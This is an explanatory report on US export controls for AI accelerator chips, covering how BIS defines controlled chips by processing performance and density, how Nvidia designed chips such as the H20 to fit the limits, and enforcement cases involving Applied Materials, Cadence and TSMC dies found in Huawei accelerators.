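# Regulating the Sale of AI Accelerator Chips: How Controls Are Enforced and How Well They Can Work

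## AI accelerators and the law that governs their sale

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that does the arithmetic for artificial intelligence, mainly multiplying large tables of numbers, with many thousands of operations at a time. The best-known examples are the data-center GPUs (graphics processing units) made by the American companies Nvidia and AMD. Developers use them to train AI models and run them for customers. Since 2022 the United States has restricted who may buy the most powerful chips, with China as the main target. These restrictions are a form of export control, the laws that set which goods may go abroad, to whom and for what purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

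The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its first rule on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022 and revised it on 25 October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). On 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, but under President Trump it announced on 13 May 2025 that it was abandoning the rule (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026). BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January 2026, eased sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The newest rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026.

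In that last text, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes "super intelligence" (SI) instead of AI, following an executive order, but the chips are the same. Other governments have their own controls. For example, Japan and the Netherlands added certain advanced chipmaking machines to their control lists in July 2023 and September 2024, according to a footnote in BIS's *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the EAR.

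### From a chip to a cluster

GPUs began as graphics hardware. Around 2010 to 2012, researchers found that the same parallel circuits suited neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind most current AI. Manufacturers have since built versions only for AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "AI chip" only for high-end data-center parts, which excludes the graphics card in an ordinary gaming computer.

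A single accelerator is of little use by itself. The manufacturer packages it with fast memory, an assembler mounts several of them (often eight) in a server alongside ordinary processors, and a data-center operator connects the servers through a high-speed network. Some newer designs join 72 accelerators in one rack. A cluster is any group of chips that works as a single system. Operators usually keep a cluster in one place, because chips sit idle while they wait for data from a distant site. The hardware can change hands at any of these stages, so the EAR has one classification number for the chip, 3A090, and another for the computer that contains it, 4A090.

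Some arithmetic shows why developers need so many chips. An H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. Suppose a developer plans a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a plausible size for a large model of the mid-2020s, and uses 40 percent of the chips' capacity. One chip would need 10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or nearly 8,000 years. To finish in 100 days, the developer would need about 29,000 chips.

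Answering a query with a trained model takes far less computation than training it, but running a large model still requires many chips. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so storing a single copy takes at least eight chips, and a company with many customers runs many copies at once.

These points do not apply to all AI. Sastry and colleagues caution that some specialized systems perform impressively with much less computing power, or compute, than the largest models use. Chip controls therefore mainly affect large general-purpose models and the few organizations able to train them.

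### Three aims that need different enforcement

Governments have at least three reasons to control AI chips, and controls that serve one well may do little for the others.

Current US law aims mainly to deny compute to a rival state. In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security justifies this on the grounds that advanced models could help a hostile military or intelligence service, including with work on weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, describes a wider effort to limit the frontier models of Chinese companies for civilian as well as military purposes. The wider description better fits a policy of restricting high-end chips, because a shortage of them would hardly slow specialized military AI, which Sastry and colleagues give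 as an example of a danger that may need little compute.

To keep chips from prohibited buyers, officials have to find out who is behind each purchase and stop the chips from being passed on after the sale. They have little need to know what approved buyers compute. Enforcement can be useful even if some chips get through. If a country wanted a million chips and smugglers brought in ten thousand, it would still have far fewer than it wanted.

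A government may instead want to know who holds large amounts of compute, whether or not it objects to them. The rules would then have to cover everyone, including American companies at home. Export law is poorly suited to this because when Nvidia sells chips to a data center in Texas, it exports nothing and needs no license. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips and a requirement that cloud providers and developers report the compute they use for training. Most owners of large clusters are established businesses that would probably file such reports if the law required them. To enforce the rules, officials would compare what owners declare with what manufacturers shipped, much as in a tax audit.

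Chips could also help governments enforce other AI rules, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size without a prior safety test, or a limit that two countries agree on by treaty. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can find an algorithm. Some proposals would go further and constrain what the chips do. Sastry and colleagues describe options including physical limits on the connections between chips, so that an owner cannot assemble them into a very large cluster, and a form of multiparty control that would prevent any one party from starting a risky training run alone. They disagree among themselves about which of these would be desirable, and they warn of threats to privacy and of too much power in too few hands.

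This last kind of enforcement requires evidence of how chips are used as well as who owns them, and under a treaty that evidence has to convince a partner who expects to be cheated. Small leaks also matter more, because a hidden cluster of 30,000 chips would be enough for the training run calculated above, even though it might barely change the balance of computing power between two large countries.

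The aims can also conflict. Sastry and colleagues list decoupling among the risks of controlling compute, because a state that cannot buy foreign chips has more reason to make its own, and those chips would not appear in any registry that foreign sellers keep. Denying chips to a state may therefore reduce the visibility that a later agreement would need. American policy also has a commercial side. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for exporting American AI hardware and models to every country willing to join an American alliance. Miller & Chevalier observes that since the start of 2025 Washington has increasingly used export controls as a general tool of foreign policy.

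### When US law applies to a chip

The EAR applies only to items under the jurisdiction of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which are legally described as "subject to the EAR". According to the BIS chapter on scope, these are all items in the United States, all items of US origin anywhere in the world, and certain foreign-made goods. The owner of such an item has to check whether a license is needed, though jurisdiction alone does not create that need. For a chip of US origin, the duty to check remains after every resale.

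Companies that misjudge whether the EAR covers their products can face large penalties. Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking machines, moved some assembly and testing to South Korea after the US blacklisted one of its customers. Its compliance staff wrongly concluded that the Korean work made the machines foreign goods, using a test from import law that is not in the EAR. In February 2026 the company agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of its sales to that customer.

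Foreign-made goods matter a great deal here, because American companies design most AI accelerators while factories in Taiwan make them. A chip can travel from Taiwan to a buyer in Asia without ever touching American soil. The foreign direct product rule closes that gap. In the version that BIS wrote for advanced computing, an accelerator made abroad is subject to the EAR if either of two things is true:

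- it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, such as American chip-design programs;
- it comes from a plant in which a major component is itself the direct product of such technology or software. "Major component" means any equipment essential to production, including the machines that test finished chips.

Advanced chip plants generally depend on American tools, so the second condition formally covers nearly all of them. The rule applies to chips bound for any country, and Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept that scope when it withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026. BIS has also warned that using Ascend chips made by Huawei, the Chinese technology company, may violate US export controls. Such broad jurisdiction is harder to enforce than to claim, and BIS has few means of acting on that warning inside China.

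US export controls can reach goods made in Europe. In June 2026 BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million over sensors and automotive software that two of its subsidiaries made in Germany. The plants used equipment that counted as a direct product of US technology, and Bosch knew that Huawei or its affiliates would receive the goods. The goods fell under an older foreign direct product rule, from 2020, and BIS found that Bosch's small US export-control team lacked the expertise to deal with it.

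### When a sale needs a license

Whether a transaction needs a license depends on the item's classification, its destination, the end user and the end use, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security phrases the first three as the questions "What is it?", "Where is it going?" and "Who will receive it?"

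Classifying an item means finding its numbered entry on the Commerce Control List. Performance thresholds determine whether a chip falls under entry 3A090. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are labeled EAR99, and sellers can ship most of them to most places without a license.

Whether an AI chip sale needs a license depends on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the chips are shipped. China belongs to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, and shipments there need a license. So do sales to any company that has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent does, wherever the company buys the chips. BIS introduced this headquarters test in 2023 and later used the AI Diffusion Rule to move it to another section of the EAR. After BIS dropped that rule, exporters asked whether the test still applied, and Holland & Knight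 (2026) reports that BIS said it does.

The end user is the party that will ultimately have the item. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains an Entity List of foreign parties that it reasonably believes are involved in activities against US security or foreign policy, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. Under BIS's rule on the list, each entry specifies which goods need a license, and almost none of the usual licensing exemptions apply. BIS can also list an address without naming a company when several suspect companies share it. In 2025 it added 142 entities, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

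A listing traditionally applied only to the named party, so its unlisted subsidiaries could still buy. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed parties. During trade negotiations with China, it then suspended this change until 9 November 2026. Miller & Chevalier expected the change to take effect after that date without further action, unless the talks led to another delay.

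End use is what the buyer will do with the item. Some uses require a license even when the buyer and the country would not, such as work on a supercomputer in China or, since November 2026, supplying a data center that rents large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. These rules depend on what the seller knows, and BIS does not accept willful ignorance as an excuse. Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, sold to a Chinese customer that was an alias of a military university on the Entity List. BIS held that Cadence had "reason to know" who the customer was. The company pleaded guilty in 2025, with penalties and forfeitures totaling $140 million.

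The same questions apply to every export, reexport and in-country transfer. An export is a shipment out of the United States, a reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country. The law treats a shipment that passes through a third country as an export to its final destination. Suppose a reseller in Dublin lawfully buys a server with eight H200s, then sells it to the Irish subsidiary of a company based in Beijing. Even if the server stays in the same building, the sale is an in-country transfer to a buyer with a Chinese parent, so it needs a U.S. license.

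The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides applications under a stated policy for each type of case, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or case-by-case review. BIS reports that it handled about 30,500 applications across all goods in 2025 and took 62 days on average.

### Who answers for a violation

Liability extends beyond the exporter. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section on export controls, no one may buy, store, use, sell, transport, finance, forward or service an item while knowing that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. Warehouse owners, freight companies, banks and data-center operators can therefore be liable. It is also an offense to lie to officials about a shipment, to attempt a violation or to conspire to commit one.

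Criminal punishment requires willful conduct. The Justice Department prosecutes these cases, and the maximum for each violation is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. A court must also order forfeiture of the proceeds and of property used in the crime. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles civil cases and can impose a fine without proving willfulness, so a company that misread the rules may still face a large fine. The civil maximum in BIS's *Penalties* guidance, as of January 2025, is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For any sale above about $187,000, the maximum is twice the transaction value, so it increases with the size of an AI server order.

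BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars its target from taking part in any transaction subject to the EAR and makes it unlawful for others to deal with the target in such transactions. BIS can issue a temporary order of up to 180 days without first hearing from the target, and an order based on certain criminal convictions can last ten years.

These powers work best against people and companies with something to lose in the United States. BIS staff abroad are expected to respect the host country's laws as far as possible, and an American court cannot imprison a buyer in China who never leaves the country. The practical sanctions against such a buyer are the Entity List and the denial order, and both depend on sellers, shippers and banks elsewhere recognizing the buyer who returns under another name.

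## Defining which chips are covered

An exporter has to work out before shipping whether a chip falls under entry 3A090, and officials have to reach the same answer when they check. BIS therefore defines the entry by numbers that an exporter can calculate from the chip's data sheet and the size of its silicon.

### Total processing performance and performance density

Total processing performance (TPP) measures how much arithmetic a chip can do. The formula appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which reprints the whole entry:

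TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. Data sheets usually count that as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. In practice, a seller can calculate TPP by multiplying the advertised rate by the number of bits in each input. A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or with 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

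Chips typically run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying speed by bit length puts different formats on a common scale. If a chip's formats give different totals, the highest one counts. Sellers must leave out the higher speeds they advertise for "sparse" data, where the chip skips some zeros.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, in square millimetres. Only logic dies made with modern non-planar transistors count toward the area. A chip falls under 3A090.a if it has either:

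- a TPP of 4,800 or more;
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

Paragraph 3A090.b covers a weaker tier, with either:

- a TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800, and a density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92;
- a TPP of 1,600 or more, and a density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92.

BIS set these limits in October 2023, and Morrison Foerster's list of changes in the November 2026 rule includes no new limits.

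For the H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2022, the calculation is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and 15,832 ÷ 814 gives a density of 19.4. The B200, from Nvidia's current Blackwell family, needs one more step because its advertised speed of 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second assumes sparsity. Halving that figure for ordinary data and multiplying by 4 gives 40,000. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) cites the same advertised speed. The other rows below use Nvidia's published specifications in the same way. The B200's die area is approximate.

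| Chip | Peak rate that counts (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 624 at 8 bits | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| H100 (2022) | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| H20 (made for China) | 296 at 8 bits | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Neither |
| GeForce RTX 5090 (gaming card, 2025) | 838 at 8 bits | 6,704 | 750 | 8.9 | 3A090.a, but eligible for an exception |
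| B200 (Blackwell) | 10,000 at 4 bits | 40,000 | about 1,600 | about 25 | 3A090.a |

The A100, Nvidia's best chip of 2020, exceeds the two limits in 3A090.a by only 4 and 2 percent.

Without the density test, a seller could avoid the TPP limit by making smaller chips. A chip a quarter the size of an H100 would have a TPP of about 3,960, which is below the 4,800 limit, but 3A090.a would still cover it because its density would still be 19.4. To avoid the controls, the designer would have to divide the H100 into ten chips, each with a TPP just under 1,600. The buyer would then have to connect ten chips to replace one H100.

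### How Nvidia designed to the limits

The first version of the entry, from October 2022, used a different pair of tests. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, it covered a chip only if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second test made some sense because the chips in a training cluster have to share results constantly. But since a chip had to meet both conditions, Nvidia could keep a chip outside the entry by lowering just one of the two figures.

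Nvidia's A800 and H800 were versions of the A100 and H100 with the connection between chips slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 also had weaker 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific work but very little for AI. It kept the H100's TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit. Nvidia announced the H800 in March 2023 and could sell it until October. *The H20 Problem*, a paper from the think tank Institute for Progress that argued for tighter controls, puts that window at nearly seven months.

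Programmers could partly make up for the slower connection. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. An issue brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) describes how DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, about 15 percent, to manage communication with other chips. This workaround used up some computing capacity, but far less than DeepSeek would have lost without the chips.

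In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the interconnect test, added performance density and brought the A800 and H800 under control. Its rewrite of 3A090 also aimed to simplify the calculations, in response to complaints about complexity. One commenter had said that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 rule, though BIS disagreed.

The new limits left little room for an unrestricted data-center chip. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 would need 1,500 mm² to keep its density below 1.6, but chipmaking machines can print a die of at most about 858 mm². An unrestricted single-die chip therefore has to stay under a TPP of 2,400. The strongest such chip has a TPP slightly below 2,400 and a very large die, because it needs about 750 mm² to keep its density under 3.2.

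Nvidia's H20 uses the same 814 mm² die as the H100 with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled, which puts its TPP at 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400. Because BIS no longer restricted interconnect speed, Nvidia restored the chip-to-chip connection to the H100's 900 gigabytes a second.

### Why a low TPP did not make the H20 weak

The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's TPP, but the Institute for Progress rates it 20 percent better than the H100 at inference, the running of a trained model. This is because the H20 has more memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory. Its bandwidth is about 4 trillion bytes a second, compared with 3.35 trillion for the H100.

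A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip reads the model's parameters from memory but does only about two operations with each. If the model has 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each, an H100 serving a single user can read them all at most 48 times a second, and so produce at most 48 tokens a second. An H20 can produce up to 57. At that speed the H20 performs 8 trillion operations a second, less than 3 percent of its 8-bit maximum, so having less computing power than the H100 does not slow it down on this task.

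That is the best case for the H20. When a company serves many users at once, the chip reads the parameters once for all of them, and arithmetic speed starts to matter. On the same assumptions, the H20 runs out of processing capacity at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at nearly 300, so the H100 is faster from about 44 users upward. The calculation ignores the memory traffic that each conversation adds, which would favor the H20 when conversations are long. The H100 is also much better at processing prompts and at the initial training of models, which depend mainly on arithmetic. The 20 percent figure is therefore credible for some kinds of inference but misleading as a general comparison.

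Still, inference had become more important since BIS wrote its first limits. Reasoning models produce long chains of text before they answer, and developers now train models partly by having them generate many attempts. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* criticized the controls for focusing on training hardware and overlooking this shift. Chips like the H100 also have more arithmetic capacity than such work can use. According to *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a specialized inference processor, only 30 to 40 percent of these chips' power budget goes to the memory connection, and much of the rest is unused when memory is the bottleneck.

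### Controlling the memory

The H20 gets its speed from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor in the same package. Chinese accelerators need it too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) placed HBM under control in December of that year. HBM now has its own paragraph, 3A090.c, which covers memory with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of the package or stack. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the older HBM2 standard generally still seems exportable, while later, faster versions are generally restricted.

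BIS acted late in controlling high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Institute for Progress reports that news of the plan leaked nearly six months early, and that Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's worth of HBM.

BIS also left a deliberate gap in paragraph 3A090.c by exempting memory that the manufacturer has already packaged with a processor, as long as processing is the package's main function. A Chinese company therefore needed a licensed supplier to buy HBM stacks alone, but it could buy an H20 with 96 gigabytes of HBM attached. The exemption makes some sense because the buyer cannot remove the memory and put it on a Chinese processor, but the buyer can still run models on the H20 itself. The Institute for Progress proposed either covering any data-center chip packaged with memory that BIS would control if sold separately, or adding memory bandwidth to the tests in 3A090. The bandwidth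 test would be easier to adjust later.

### One metric or several

There is good evidence that TPP alone is a poor guide to how well a chip runs language models. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) searched for chip designs that would comply with the limits. The best were 4 percent faster than a restricted chip at processing the prompt and 27 percent faster at generating the answer. They also found that performance figures combined with details of a chip's architecture predicted its performance far better than theoretical compute alone, with a spread of results up to 42 times narrower.

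The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the H20 is one-sixth as powerful as the H200, which is roughly what TPP implies. The H200's memory bandwidth, however, is only about 20 percent higher.

TPP is simple, sellers publish the inputs, and two people who calculate it should get the same answer. Adding other metrics means more compliance work and more ordinary products caught by accident. The effect of an added metric also depends on how the tests combine. In 2022 a chip was controlled only if it met both tests, so Nvidia could avoid the controls by failing the second one. If meeting any one test is enough, each added test can cover designs that the others miss, as a memory-bandwidth limit would have covered the H20.

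BIS has so far added metrics to its licensing requirements without changing the definition of a covered chip. Under its January 2026 policy for sales to China, described in Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), applicants must report memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power as well as TPP, and an outside laboratory must confirm the specifications. A 25 percent import tariff from the same week also uses more than one metric. One of its bands covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second, which includes the H200, at about 15,800 and 4,800. Such a narrow band works for taxing a known product, but it would make a poor export limit because a designer could move a chip outside it by slightly raising or lowering the chip's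 specifications.

### Adding up weaker chips

A limit on each chip does not stop a buyer from using more of them. By the spring of 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s, which the Institute for Progress estimates is about 1.33 million chips. That order equals about 200,000 H100s in TPP and about 1.6 million in memory bandwidth. Using many weak chips takes more electricity, networking and programming effort, so the per-chip limit still imposes a burden.

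BIS regulates clusters through a separate supercomputer rule, which also applies to chips below the 3A090 limits. A seller needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a Chinese machine with at least 200 petaflops of 32-bit performance (200,000 trillion operations a second), or 100 petaflops at 64 bits, in 41,600 cubic feet or less. Using the H20's rate in TF32, a shortened version of the 32-bit format, the Institute for Progress calculated that about 2,700 H20s would reach the limit, so the three companies would have had to build around 500 separate clusters to stay within the law. At the chip's ordinary 32-bit rate, the limit would be about 4,500 chips and the number of clusters nearly 300, which is still an implausible way for companies developing large models to build data centers.

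Soon after the paper appeared, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it H20 exports violated the supercomputer rule. The Trump administration approved H20 sales again that August, which City Journal called misguided.

The supercomputer rule is hard to apply because a seller rarely knows what else is in the customer's building. One commenter on the 2022 rule pointed out that a Chinese operator could buy a system below the limit and quietly upgrade it later with parts from another supplier. BIS answered that it would add more supercomputer operators to the Entity List and expected sellers to evaluate the information they receive in the normal course of business. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that export controls rest on the assumption that someone can prevent buyers from combining weaker chips, but provide no means of doing so. The November 2026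 rule adds up TPP across a whole data center, but only for computing power supplied to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries.

### Gaming cards

The 2022 interconnect test had the useful side effect of keeping gaming cards out of 3A090, however fast they could compute, because they exchange data with the rest of the computer at far less than 600 gigabytes a second. When BIS removed the test, 3A090 came to cover the most powerful gaming cards.

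BIS dealt with this by looking at what a chip is for. A chip that its maker does not design or market for data centers is exempt if its TPP is below 4,800. At 4,800 or above, 3A090.a applies, but the seller may be able to use an exception called Notified Advanced Computing. For a sale to China, the seller must notify BIS in advance and wait to hear whether it wants a full license application. Nvidia chose to keep the RTX 5090 D, the Chinese version of its top gaming card, under the limit. It advertised the card at 2,375 trillion sparse 4-bit operations a second. Halving that for sparsity and multiplying by 4 bits gives a TPP of 4,750.

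The exemption spares a large consumer market, but it depends on how a chip is marketed. The same chip can be exempt on a gaming card and controlled on a data-center card, and buyers can still put gaming cards in servers. Ning and Wentzlaff suggest that policymakers instead use architectural features to specify a type of chip that plays games well but is inherently limited at AI. Regulators would then not need to judge what the seller intended. However, chip companies would have to build to that specification, and it would not change cards already on the market.

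### Fixed or moving limits

BIS has kept the 4,800 figure since 2022 while chips have become much faster. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate from data on 102 Nvidia data-center GPUs that 16-bit performance doubles every 1.43 years. At that rate, it grows about elevenfold in five years.

A fixed limit suits a government that wants to hold a rival at a set level, because the gap widens as chips improve, without any new rule. Nvidia's B300, a later Blackwell chip, has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20. But more ordinary products exceed the limit each year, as gaming cards already have. The limit also becomes less effective as the rival's own chips approach or pass it. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider the H200 only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C, although they estimate Huawei's 2025 production capacity at about 5 percent of Nvidia's.

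Officials could tie the limit to the best American chip instead, but the rival would then get better hardware every year. A limit of one-tenth of that chip's performance would have allowed a TPP of about 500 in 2020 and about 5,600 in 2025, which is more than the A100's.

The US government has changed its licensing policy but not the thresholds in 3A090. In December 2025 it agreed to let approved customers buy the H200, which reduced the gap that Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate from 23.6 to 3.54. Both figures assume that the controls work and that no company outside US jurisdiction sells a comparable chip.

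One limit in the entry, on transistor count, rises on a schedule. A company that makes chips for others may not know the chips' TPP, so BIS requires it to presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a unless it has specified evidence to the contrary. One form of evidence is that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. An H100 has 80 billion. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

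Whenever BIS tightens a limit, it has to decide how much notice to give. After the 2022 rule, companies asked for longer delays to study it. BIS replied that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts. The later rush to buy HBM supports that argument.

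## Choosing where in the supply chain to apply the rule

Once a government has defined a controlled chip, it has to decide which companies must refuse to sell it. It can place that duty on Nvidia, or on the server makers and resellers that handle the chip later. It can also restrict the factories and toolmakers that a rival would need to produce its own chips. The table lists the stages from chip design to data center, with approximate market shares from 2024 or 2025.

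| Stage | Main companies | Governments with direct authority |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, with about three-quarters of world sales | United States, Germany |
| Lithography machines | ASML, with all extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines and over 90 percent of the best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) ones; Nikon | Netherlands, Japan |
| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
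| Fabrication | TSMC, with about 70 percent of contract chipmaking and nearly all leading accelerators; Samsung; Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | SK Hynix, with over half; Samsung and Micron, with about a fifth each | South Korea, United States |
| Packaging | TSMC for most leading accelerators; ASE; Amkor | Taiwan, United States |
| Chip design | Nvidia, with over 80 percent of accelerators sold on the open market; AMD | United States |
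| Server assembly | Foxconn, with about 40 percent by its own account; Quanta, Wistron, Dell, Supermicro and others | Taiwan, United States, countries with assembly plants |
| Distribution and resale | Hundreds of companies or more, none dominant | The country of each seller |
| Data centers | Thousands of operators, though a few American cloud companies own much of the capacity | The country where the building stands |

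The United States also claims authority over most of the foreign companies in the table through the foreign direct product rule.

### What each company can find out

Companies that sell chip-design software know which customers are working on advanced chips, because those customers need updates and a file that unlocks the program. However, the companies do not see what customers design with the software. A customer with a working or pirated copy can keep using it after sales stop.

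A lithography machine projects the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines can print very fine patterns in one pass, while deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of a longer wavelength and need several passes to do the same. SMIC, China's largest foundry (a company that makes chips for other companies), produces 7-nanometre-class chips with DUV machines, which takes extra steps and causes more defects. Lithography machines are huge and depend on their maker for parts and repairs, so a maker such as ASML generally knows where its machines are. It cannot easily tell whether a plant is printing phone chips or accelerators, because the same machine can make both.

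A foundry knows which process it is using and how large each die is, but it may not know what the chip can do. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that contracts can forbid a foundry from analyzing a customer's design files, and that performance is hard to judge from those files. The processor and its memory are joined only during packaging, so the packager is the first company to handle the complete part.

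Nvidia knows the exact performance of its chips and which server makers receive them. The server maker knows the delivery address. A reseller may know only the next buyer, which could be a shell company. The data-center operator is best placed to know whose programs are running. Officials therefore have to get information about the chip from the companies that make it, and information about the user mostly from the companies that sell or run it.

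### Slow controls on few firms, fast controls on many

Suppose a country has 100 lithography machines and plans to buy 20 more each year. A ban on new machines does not immediately reduce its chip output. After five years, though, the country has 100 machines instead of 200, which is half its planned capacity, assuming the old machines still run and no domestic company has built a substitute. A ban on finished accelerators stops legal imports starting with the next shipment.

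Stockpiles add to the delay. Ten months after BIS put HBM under control, TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, said it had found older HBM in several samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C, along with parts from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). This fits earlier reports that Huawei had stocked up before the ban, though the teardown alone cannot show when Huawei bought the memory.

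Upstream controls also affect more ordinary trade. A DUV machine can make chips for cars and washing machines, so a country that loses access to it loses much more than AI hardware. A rule on accelerators is narrower, but it must be enforced at every distributor and reseller, while the rule for EUV machines must be enforced at only one company. American smuggling prosecutions mostly concern the accelerator end of the chain.

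Neither type of control works well alone. If a government blocks only finished chips, it gives a rival country's factories a protected home market. If it blocks only chipmaking machines, the rival can still buy chips from Nvidia. The United States blocks both, so it has to enforce rules at nearly every stage in the table.

### Selling software and machines to blacklisted customers

Even where there are few sellers, a customer can buy under another name. The Chinese military university that bought from Cadence under an alias had been on the Entity List since 2015 because of supercomputers that US officials linked to nuclear weapons work. Cadence kept selling to it until 2021. Prosecutors said employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary had hidden the customer's identity from the company's compliance staff.

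The US government can impose a software control quickly. In May 2025 it told the three big design-software companies that they needed licenses to sell to China, and it lifted the requirement in early July during trade negotiations. The episode shows that the government can restrict the sellers, but it was too short to show much about how long Chinese designers could manage with the software they already have.

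Applied Materials, by contrast, knew that SMIC was the customer for the machines it finished in South Korea. The research firm Kharon describes dozens of systems that Applied had partly built in the United States. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) reports 56 shipments worth about $126 million. According to the law firm, the $252 million penalty was the legal maximum, and Applied must also carry out two internal audits of its export compliance. The Bureau of Industry and Security called the penalty its second-highest ever. It came more than five years after the agency blacklisted SMIC, and it does not recover the machines already shipped.

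### How chips made by TSMC reached Huawei

The best-known failure happened at the fabrication stage. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest foundry, stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, when the United States extended its direct product rule to chips made for Huawei with American tools. Huawei then relied on SMIC for advanced chips.

In October 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC informed the US and Taiwanese governments. It also suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order reportedly matched the die, according to the trade publication Evertiq, citing Reuters. Sophgo is connected with Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining machines, and was not on any US blacklist at the time. Sophgo denied ever doing business with Huawei, directly or indirectly, according to Clarke, in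 *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*.

If the reports are right, the order should have failed two checks. Huawei was a prohibited end user, whichever company placed the order. The chip was also probably too powerful for any Chinese customer to buy without a license. Published figures for the Ascend 910B are around 320 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 5,100, above the 4,800 limit in 3A090.a.

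TSMC did have a vetting process. Industry insiders told DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, that TSMC asks for detailed documents on a product's uses and supply chain before it approves sensitive orders, and that it turns away many Chinese customers. Some of the rejected customers then go through design-service companies, which have their own accounts with TSMC. The research firm SemiAnalysis called TSMC's checks on end customers weak and wrote that Huawei had used many other established Chinese design firms.

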